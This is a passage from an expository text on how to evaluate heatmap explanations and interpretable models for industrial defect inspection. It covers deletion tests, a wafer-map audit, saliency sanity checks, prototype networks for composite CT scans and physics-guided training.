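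SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, answers with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The rule adds the regions in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The tip adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes after the base, for an average of 0.45. The base adds 0.1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.35. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. With $n$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

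$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ f(S \text{ with } i) - f(S) \right]$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of the other regions, $|S|$ is the number of regions in the set, and $f(S)$ is the score when only those regions are visible.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's score among image regions that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the score, a missing region must get nothing, and a region's value must not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes more. But calculating exact values for 50 regions would take $2^{50}$ runs of the model, about a million billion. Their Kernel SHAP method therefore fits a linear model to altered images, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approximates the Shapley values. Each region gets a single value, so the heatmap can't show detail finer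 than the regions.

A uniqueness proof applies only after someone has decided what "missing" means, so it gives an audit less assurance than it may seem to. An image can't have a hole in it, so the program has to fill a hidden region with something, and $f(S)$ depends on what it uses.

### Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels

If a heatmap marks the pixels that drove the output, removing them should change the output quickly. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed together with RISE, is based on this idea. It removes pixels from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap, runs the network after each step, and calculates the area under the curve of the network's score against the share of pixels removed. A small area indicates a faithful map.

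Here are two invented heatmaps for the same image, which the network initially scores at 0.90:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Score, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average of its two end scores. For map A this gives

$$0.2 \times (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.19$$

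and for map B it gives 0.54. The pixels that map A highlights first carried most of the score, while map B's hardly mattered. Since any order ends with an empty image, the score falls eventually even if the heatmap is worthless. A fair test therefore also removes pixels in random order, and a map that does no better than that has failed.

The insertion test instead starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds pixels back, beginning with those brightest in the heatmap, so a large area under the curve is good.

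Neither test needs anyone to mark the defect, which is deliberate. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, comparing its heatmap with boxes drawn around the cars would penalise the heatmap for correctly highlighting the road. On a standard collection of photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on the deletion test, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE has some advantage in this test because it also finds important pixels by blacking them out.

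Removing pixels raises the same difficulty as defining "missing" features in SHAP, because something has to take their place. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a network might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, so for insertion they started from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good network can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. These choices were sensible, but other researchers could make different ones.

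### An audit of wafer-map classifiers

Researchers often present a few convincing heatmaps for their inspection models without testing them. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found this pattern in recent work on semiconductor wafers, which they reviewed in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. One classifier they cite reached 99.88% accuracy on a balanced selection of images and was presented with three kinds of heatmap, but nobody measured how faithful the heatmaps were. They therefore ran their own audit.

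A wafer map is a diagram showing which chips on a silicon disc passed or failed their test. Failures may form a ring at the edge, a scratch or a cluster in the centre. The WM-811K collection contains 172,950 maps that people have sorted into nine classes, and about 85% of them show no defect pattern. Misreading a wafer map is unlikely to cause a death, but as in safety-critical inspection, most items are sound and the model has to recognise the few that are not.

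Jia and colleagues trained four kinds of network, each three times from different random starting weights. ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which divide the image into patches and calculate in each layer how much information each patch should take from others. This calculation is called attention. Swin-Tiny limits attention to neighbouring patches and merges patches into increasingly coarse feature maps, so Grad-CAM can be applied to it much as to a convolutional network. For ViT-Tiny, Jia and colleagues used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention values of all 12 layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the classification.

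They ran the deletion test on 594 images per architecture and set the removed pixels to zero. As controls, they removed pixels in random order and in the order given by RISE, and in a separate test they blurred pixels instead of zeroing them.

| Network and heatmap method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score | Random order | RISE order | Blurred instead of zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
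| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Balanced accuracy gives each of the nine classes equal weight. The accuracy and the main deletion score are averages over three training runs, and the last three columns come from one run per network.

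For the two most accurate networks, Grad-CAM was no better than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. Removing the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered ResNet18's confidence by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout.

ResNet18's heatmaps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, so they did no better on location than on faithfulness. The correlation between the heatmap and the failed chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny. The repeated blob was hard to see in the usual display, which lays the heatmap's colours over the wafer map, because the defects showed through and made the blob seem to change from class to class.

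These networks do have small sets of decisive pixels, so a lack of them can't explain the poor scores. In all four networks, RISE found pixels whose removal sharply lowered the network's score, giving deletion scores of about 0.1. Grad-CAM applied to ViT-Tiny got 0.492, about the same as removing pixels in random order. Heatmaps for the same network's decisions can therefore be fairly faithful or useless, depending on the method.

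The ranking stayed the same on 140 images that all four networks had classified correctly. This is evidence against the explanation that ViT-Tiny did better because it was the least accurate of the four, and a weak classifier might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain. Jia and colleagues suggest instead that Attention Rollout did better because it uses values that the network itself uses to pass information along, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly and on a coarser scale. Swin-Tiny's last feature map, for example, had only four values for the whole wafer. Their explanation is plausible, but four networks aren't enough to establish a general rule.

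Averaged over the four networks, their own heatmap methods did worst on wafers without a defect pattern, with deletion scores from 0.593 to 0.873. For DenseNet121, Grad-CAM often produced a blank map for these wafers. The test is probably part of the problem, because zeroing pixels on a clean wafer adds no defect and so should do little to lower the network's confidence that the wafer is clean. These results matter for inspection because every missed crack is in a part that the model classified as sound, and the deletion test can hardly assess heatmaps for such items.

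### What the blurring test means for audit evidence

When Jia and colleagues blurred the highlighted pixels instead of zeroing them, ResNet18 rose from third place to first and ViT-Tiny fell from first to third, although the heatmaps and the networks were unchanged.

The background of a wafer map has the value zero, so zeroing a failed chip erases it. Blurring mixes the chip's value with those of its neighbours, so a compact cluster of failures may remain as a smudge that the network still recognises. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps pick out small spots precisely, so they gain most from zeroing and lose most from blurring. Jia and colleagues consider zeroing the better choice for wafers, with good reason, but their reasoning applies only where zero means that nothing is there.

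Radiographs and ultrasonic images have no such obvious neutral value. A patch of zeros in a radiograph may look like a void or a dense inclusion, so the test could create the kind of feature the network is trained to find. In an ultrasonic image, zero means no echo, which is normal inside sound metal, but a missing echo from the far wall can be a sign of a flaw. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes filling the gap with synthetic content that matches the surroundings. For a weld, this would ideally be sound metal. The result would then also depend on the model that generates the content, which would need testing too.

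A deletion score therefore depends on the network, the heatmap method and the type of removal. If a supplier reports that its heatmaps scored 0.21, an auditor should ask how the supplier removed the pixels and what score removing them in random order gave under the same conditions. Jia and colleagues give random-order scores only for zeroing, so readers can't tell whether ResNet18's 0.559 under blurring is a good score. The auditor should also insist that the supplier choose the type of removal before seeing the results and justify it from the physics of the inspection. Otherwise the supplier could try several types and report only the best score.

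Even RISE is not a dependable reference on every dataset. Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials such as metal nuts, leather and carpet. This time they trained each network only once, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. With pixels set to zero, RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, and Grad-CAM did better for three of the four networks. A finer mask grid did not consistently improve the results, and the researchers could not establish the cause.

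MVTec AD includes outlines of the defects, so a heatmap's overlap with the defects can be compared with its faithfulness. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects (0.244, where 1 is a perfect match) but had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own methods, 0.770. ResNet18's overlapped much less (0.133) but had the best deletion score, 0.413. The overlaps are low partly because the researchers counted the brighter half of every heatmap as highlighted. Still, choosing the method with the most overlap would have meant choosing the least faithful one.

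Grad-CAM does pass such tests elsewhere. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM on 200 images of hands, compared with 0.211 for random order. The test used blurring, which had narrowed the differences on wafers. The wafer audit is therefore a reason to test Grad-CAM on the actual model and parts, not to reject it altogether. The computing time is manageable, since making RISE maps for 200 test flaws would take 800,000 runs, or a little over two hours at 10 milliseconds each.

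### The earlier tests that began the doubt

Researchers had found reasons to distrust heatmaps years before the wafer audit. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change completely.

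Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers they randomised, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, so the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible even though the values changed.

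Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the training images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

Later work disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, since its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the images. Passing also doesn't show that a heatmap is correct, because the map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but did no better than chance on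 the convolutional wafer networks.

Two studies of chest X-rays measured how well heatmaps locate abnormalities. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared heatmaps from eight methods with regions that people had marked. They used a score that reaches 1 if the brightest pixels coincide with the marked region. For a low baseline, they averaged all the marked regions in the data used to develop the networks and applied the same average map to every patient. For a high baseline, they trained separate networks to find the regions directly.

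| | Best heatmap method (XRAI) | Same average map for everyone | Network trained to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed map beat seven of the eight methods, although it did not depend on the patient's X-ray. XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions, located pneumonia best but failed the test with random weights because its maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. The same could happen with welds. Cracks tend to start in certain places, such as the weld root, so a heatmap that always highlighted the root would often be in the right place without revealing anything about the model.

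All eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria, which also included whether two separately trained networks gave similar heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation passed the random-weights test here, unlike in 2018. Arun and colleagues had set their own threshold for this test, under which a map passed if it changed at least as much as it would for a different patient. They recommend that anyone who wants to know where an abnormality is train a network to locate it. This is good advice for inspection too, although knowing where a network found a crack does not explain why it identified one there.

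*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its overlap with the correct region was 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the region 29.4% less often, although Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings. The gap was widest for small or complicated shapes, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% worse. This is discouraging for detecting cracks, which are usually small and irregular.

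The networks in this study recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the device in only 36% of cases. The networks may have used other clues, such as signs of a seriously ill patient, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what they used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the heatmap method may cause poor localisation, and studying localisation alone can't show which. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

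Some later medical results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. The few lesions that the heatmaps missed or barely highlighted were mostly very small or faint. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, and judged that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. The model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review did not cover its mistakes. Neither result measures faithfulness, because a network that combined signs of the tumour with the style of the scanner could do equally well.

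### What heatmaps can still do

Heatmaps help developers form ideas about what might be wrong with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME heatmaps, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted it.

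Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut they had not planted. Their network distinguished doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They checked the data and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of images per class, and accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

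In this second case the heatmap raised the suspicion, and the composition of the data and the retraining confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues did the same when they swapped the letters on X-rays after heatmaps highlighted them. A coarse or partly unfaithful map is good enough for this purpose, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. An error matters far more if the map is used to support a claim that the model is safe.

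The shortcuts in these examples were also easy to see because each occupied its own part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that uses sepia tone to classify photographs as "retro", because the tone covers the whole image rather than particular superpixels. Film grain, exposure and compression also affect the whole image. If a network distinguished cracked welds from sound ones by the exposure settings each laboratory used, the shortcut would have no separate region for a heatmap to highlight. The heatmap might well highlight the weld instead, giving the developer no reason to suspect a problem.

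## Can an inspection model be built so that its reasoning is readable?

A heatmap explains a model's output after the fact, sometimes wrongly, and the model itself stays opaque. Developers could instead build a model whose reasoning people can follow directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should do so for any high-stakes decision. It appeared in a journal in 2019, and the papers on all three inspection models described below cite it.

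### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in, for example, 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a network judges welds partly by wall thickness, and one factory makes only thin walls while another makes only thick ones. A rule that uses the factory instead of the thickness could reproduce the network's results without describing what the network computes. Heatmaps also don't show how a network uses the pixels they highlight. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

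This proves less than it seems to, because a description can be incomplete and still be true. RISE, for example, correctly records how a model's score changes when parts of an image are hidden. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries or trends, which would at least discourage people from reading them as the model's reasons.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models must be more accurate, which is the usual defence of them. Her claim applies mainly to data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped much more, because it allowed the team to correct the data and discard false assumptions.

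She also gives a technical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. With a finite dataset, many models usually perform about equally well while disagreeing on individual cases. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular task. Real flaws are scarce in inspection, so the set should be large, but that scarcity also means that two models with equal test scores may behave very differently on cracks that weren't in the test.

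Rudin accepts that images are a harder case, since deep learning brought large gains there and it is less clear what an interpretable model would look like. She still believes that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

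### Sizing a crack from seven numbers per image

Pyle's work on pipeline cracks includes a design that makes the network's inputs readable. Ultrasonic arrays on either side of a crack produce four images of it, each from a different wave path. A program crops each image to 10 by 20 pixels around the crack, which leaves 800 pixel values. It then fits a smooth elliptical hill, known as a two-dimensional Gaussian, to each image:

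$$I(x,z) \approx A \exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right) + B$$

Here $I(x,z)$ is the brightness at a point, and $u$ and $v$ are the distances from the hill's centre along two axes that the program can rotate. Seven numbers describe the hill: its height $A$, the two coordinates of its centre, its two widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_z$, its angle, and the background level $B$. The program adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the hill and the image. The four images give 28 numbers, and a neural network estimates the crack's depth from these.

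As in the sizing experiment described earlier, Pyle trained the network on simulated cracks and tested it on 1,269 sets of real images of slots machined into steel. The comparison included a convolutional network applied to the cropped images and the traditional method of drawing a box around the brightest part of the indication. It also included principal components, which are abstract patterns that capture most of the variation in the images but have no physical meaning.

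| Method | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network on the images | 0.58 mm |
| Network on the Gaussian numbers | 0.71 mm |
| Network on seven principal components per image | 0.73 mm |
| Network on the size, position and brightness of the box | 0.84 mm |
| Longest side of the box, without a network | 1.26 mm |

Using the readable inputs therefore increased the error by 0.13 mm, or about 23%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the sizing accuracy the pipeline operator needs. The result was still 44% better than that of the traditional box, a method anyone can follow with a ruler.

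An inspector can check each of the 28 numbers against the image, but not how the network combines them. The network had only 76% fewer weights than the convolutional one. Pyle had to use SHAP, a post-hoc method of the kind Rudin wants to avoid, to find out how the network used its inputs. SHAP is more useful here than on pixels, however, because an engineer can compare a statement like "the length of the indication raised the estimate" with physics. The four most influential inputs were the brightness of the indication in two images and its length in the other two. Brighter and longer indications raised the estimate, as they should. The network also raised its estimates for cracks close to an array, which look too short because the beam doesn't reach their full extent.

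Pyle argued that the fitting step guarantees that an estimate depends on the indication and not on something else in the image. The test data contain three exceptions, in which the crack was barely visible in some of the images and the program fitted a wide hill mostly to background noise. Unusual SHAP values drew attention to these cases, though a simple check of how well the hill fitted might have done so too.

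A short formula may not be able to replace the network, although the 28 numbers are the kind of meaningful data for which Rudin expects simple models to do well. When Pyle tried different network sizes, the error on the data used to choose the design was 0.64 mm with about 3,300 weights and 0.39 mm with about 600,000, so the relationship is probably complicated. The design also assumes that someone has already found the crack, so it does not help with missed cracks.

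### Comparing a scan with six examples

Rudin's example for images is the prototype network, which classifies an image by its similarity to examples. The original version, ProtoPNet, compares regions of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. The comparison is part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have used such models to inspect power grids visually.

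*Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to have readable reasoning, which inspects SiC/SiC composites. These materials consist of silicon carbide fibres in a silicon carbide matrix and are candidates for the hot parts of aircraft engines. Safran Ceramics, which makes such parts, helped fund the work. The team scanned four laboratory specimens that it had deliberately made with many defects, and cut the scans into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Annotators looked at 39,019 patches one by one. About 2.7% of all the patches contained a defect, so the team removed most of the sound ones, keeping 1,400 patches with defects and 2,784 without.

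The network classifies a patch in four steps.

1. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, turns the patch into a list of 2,048 numbers called an embedding. The program rescales these so that each varies by a similar amount across the training patches.
2. Six prototypes are points in the same space. Three stand for sound material (pure air, healthy matrix, and matrix bordering on air) and three for defects (pores, line-like defects, and a mixture of both). For each prototype $k$, the program calculates $d_k^2$, the average squared difference between its 2,048 numbers and those of the patch.
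3. The prototype's score is $-d_k^2/\tau$, so a closer prototype scores higher. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest one dominates.
4. The program pools the three scores on each side and converts the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{defect}) = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{defect}} e^{-d_k^2/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all } k} e^{-d_k^2/\tau}}$$

Here is an invented patch, with $\tau = 1$:

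| Prototype | $d_k^2$ | $e^{-d_k^2}$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pores | 0.5 | 0.607 | 43% |
| Line-like defects | 1.5 | 0.223 | 16% |
| Pores and lines | 2.0 | 0.135 | 10% |
| Matrix bordering on air | 1.0 | 0.368 | 26% |
| Healthy matrix | 3.0 | 0.050 | 4% |
| Pure air | 4.0 | 0.018 | 1% |

The three defect prototypes contribute 0.965 of the total 1.401, which gives a defect probability of 0.69. An ordinary network would output only that probability, but here the inspector also learns that the patch most resembles a pore and that the main alternative is a harmless edge of the part.

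The team's first set of prototypes failed. It had only two for sound material, one for air and one for healthy matrix. In the embedding, patches showing the edge of the part were further from healthy matrix than pure air was, because the network had arranged patches mainly by contrast. During training, the two sound prototypes merged into a single concept of uniform brightness, and harmless edges were grouped with defects. The team added the third sound prototype to represent edges, and chose the examples for each kind of defect so that half contained an edge.

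This episode is good evidence for Rudin's view that readable models are easier to repair. The engineers could describe the problem in ordinary words and fix it by adding a category. But an expert who knew the material had to choose six examples for every prototype, and keeping the prototypes in place required a cost function with ten terms. The team set the weights of those terms partly by trial runs. The term that ties each prototype to the expert's examples did the most to stop the prototypes from merging.

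### Equal accuracy, more missed defects

Peña Corredor and colleagues compared the prototype network with an ordinary ResNet-50 on 418 patches that they had kept out of training.

| | Ordinary network | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Defective patches missed, out of 152 | 5 | 13 |
| Sensitivity (share of defective patches found) | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| False calls, out of 266 sound patches | 12 | 5 |
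| Calibration error | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The prototype network missed more than twice as many defects as the ordinary network, but it made fewer false calls, so their accuracy differed by only a single patch. Accuracy counts both errors equally, although a miss is far more dangerous. Under Rudin's proposed ban, a regulator judging by accuracy would probably have to reject the ordinary network, while one judging by sensitivity might well keep it. The ban would therefore have to define "the same level of performance" before it could work as a rule.

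The team considers the lower sensitivity a reasonable trade-off, because an expert has to review every positive result anyway and can now see the reason for it. That is a good argument about false calls, but it doesn't cover the 13 missed patches, because nobody would read their explanations.

It is less certain that interpretability caused the extra misses. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals for the two sensitivities overlap (0.936 to 0.993 and 0.868 to 0.959). The team also chose each network's decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, which weights misses and false calls equally. Across all thresholds, the two networks separated defective from sound patches about equally well, with an AUC of 0.993 for the ordinary network and 0.994 for the prototype network. Lowering the prototype network's threshold might therefore recover much of the lost sensitivity, but with more false calls.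 The team didn't report its performance at a lower threshold, which would be the first result to ask for before concluding that readable reasoning leads to more missed defects.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked online participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. By that standard, the accuracy lost in the composite study is trivial. But the participants knew little about machine learning and were answering a hypothetical question, and an airline passenger might weigh missed defects differently.

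The calibration results also depend on how many of the patches are defective. An error of 0.027 means that, after the team rescaled the outputs, the network's confidence was off by less than three percentage points on average. Before rescaling, the ordinary network had been overconfident and the prototype network too cautious. In the invented example, the correction would raise 0.69 to 0.79. This calibration holds for data in which about a third of the patches are defective. If the proportion were 2.7%, as in the original scans, and nothing else changed, only about 17% of patches given a confidence of 79% would be defective. Production parts should have even fewer defects, so a plant would have to recalibrate the model on its own mix of parts.

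All the test patches came from the same four specimens as the training patches, so they shared a scanner and a production batch, and some may have shown neighbouring parts of the same defects. High scores therefore show that the network can recognise further patches from those specimens, but not how it would perform on a fifth specimen, let alone a production part with a different fibre layout. The same is true of the ordinary network. The readable output wouldn't necessarily reveal a failure, because the formula always divides 100% among the six prototypes. A patch containing something new, such as a metal particle, would still be described as some mixture of air, matrix, pores and lines.

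### Does similarity mean the same to the network as to an expert?

A prototype network's reasoning becomes readable only after millions of unreadable weights have turned the image into an embedding. An inspector can use "This patch is close to the pore prototype" as a reason only if distance in the embedding space reflects similarity in the ways that matter. The failed first set of prototypes shows that it does not always do so. An expert would consider both a clean edge and healthy matrix sound, but the network had placed them far apart.

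Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNets trained to identify 200 species of birds. In one experiment, they altered small areas of a photograph by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still named the right species, but it now rated the bird's belly as highly similar to the prototype of a bird's head. Nobody is likely to tamper with turbine scans in this way, so the experiment mainly shows that such a mismatch is possible.

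Their other experiment is closer to practice. They applied strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 species before training, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The network found close matches between compressed test images of these species and its prototypes. With the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue, but its explanations showed only pairs of similar-looking bird parts and did not reveal this.

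As with the lead letter in the corner of the radiograph, the model relied on an irrelevant clue, even though it was supposed to be interpretable. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed the hospital clues in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays. The JPEG experiment shows that this is too optimistic for prototype networks, at least when the clue covers the whole image. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, could have the same effect. They don't reject prototype networks, and they found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but the network somewhat less accurate.

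Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched image parts looked, and compared the ratings with the scores of ProtoTree, a prototype network in the form of a decision tree. The correlation was 0.06, so the two were almost unrelated. There was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. The participants were not bird experts, and trained inspectors looking at pores might agree with a network more often, but this would need to be tested.

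A high similarity score also doesn't show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture. A patch in a CT scan might match the pore prototype because it contains a round hole or merely because it contains a dark spot, which would be a poor reason to reject a part. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on these networks and found that the main problem was the quality and number of the prototypes.

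Making the prototypes more distinct is difficult. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that several prototypes tend to drift towards the same image region, because the training objective for correct classification outweighs the penalties meant to keep them apart. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), prototypes that mixed several concepts were split into consistent ones, and accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. This suggests more directly than the composite study that interpretability can reduce accuracy, although the result comes from an artificial set of bird images.

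The composite network has a further gap between its calculation and what the inspector sees, because the pictures it displays are a good guide to its prototypes but not exact renderings of them. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the embedding of a real training patch, so it shows the inspector the same patch it compares the image with. Peña Corredor and colleagues started each prototype from a real patch but then let training move it. They display the training patches nearest to it, which are usually not the ones the expert chose. For example, some patches near the line-like prototype contain isolated pores.

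*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical uses, recommends testing each link in such an explanation separately. One test is to remove the highlighted region and check whether the similarity falls. Another checks whether experts find the prototype meaningful, and a third checks whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone. None of the surveyed studies carried out all five recommended tests, and only two involved people using the explanations. An expert chose the composite network's examples, which makes them more likely to be meaningful, but Peña Corredor and colleagues didn't test whether inspectors make better decisions with the network.

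### Steering a network towards the physics

Developers can also keep an ordinary network and use expert knowledge to influence what it learns. Talies and colleagues did this for crack tips by penalising networks whose heatmaps departed from the stress field. They tried two targets based on that field, one with a sharp boundary around the highly stressed region and one that faded gradually. As a control, they also steered some networks towards corners of the image, where there should be little to learn. They trained ten networks for each target and ten without steering.

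| Target for the heatmap | Prediction loss | Single-region rate on unfamiliar data | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, sharp boundary | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| No steering | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Lower values are better for both the prediction loss and the deletion score, which is measured here by adding noise to the highlighted pixels. Interpretability did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. Both versions of the stress field improved predictions on familiar data.

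On unfamiliar data, from a specimen with a different geometry and loading, only the sharp version helped. The gradual version did worse on average than no steering, and its results varied widely between training runs. These data had no labels, so the researchers counted how often a network marked exactly one connected region. Each image has one crack tip, so marking no region or several is certainly wrong. But because a single region in the wrong place counts as a success, a rate of 0.94 does not mean 94% accuracy.

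The misled networks predicted about as well as the unsteered ones. The researchers suggest that even a bad target drew them away from the noisy crack path. Training may also be able to move a heatmap without much changing what the network relies on. The deletion scores support this second explanation, because the misled networks' heatmaps became less faithful during steering, with the score rising from 0.47 to 0.59 for the single corner. For the stress-field targets, the scores improved as they fell from 0.51 to 0.36 and from 0.47 to 0.31, so steering seems to have changed what those networks relied on as well as their heatmaps.

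If a network is trained to produce heatmaps that match the stress field, a match is not independent evidence that the network uses the stress field, so an auditor should treat its heatmaps with caution. Better accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the stress field either. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, guided training with heatmaps from a previously trained network, without any physics, and accuracy still improved on several sets of defect images.

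The method also requires someone to know in advance where the evidence should be. For a crack tip, a 1957 formula describes the surrounding stresses, but Talies and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks have such a usable target. A sound weld has no crack tip and therefore no such target.

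## Can written explanations or a look at a model's internal features do better?

A heatmap marks an area without explaining why, and a prototype network can only compare a scan with the few examples its developers chose. Researchers are trying two other approaches. A vision-language model writes its reason in ordinary sentences, which suits an inspector. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the numbers inside a network into patterns that people can name, which mainly helps developers and auditors.

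### A verdict with a written reason

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An image encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each token on the image, the question and the tokens already written. An inspector could ask whether a blade has a crack, where the crack is and what may have caused it, without anyone training a new model for that blade.

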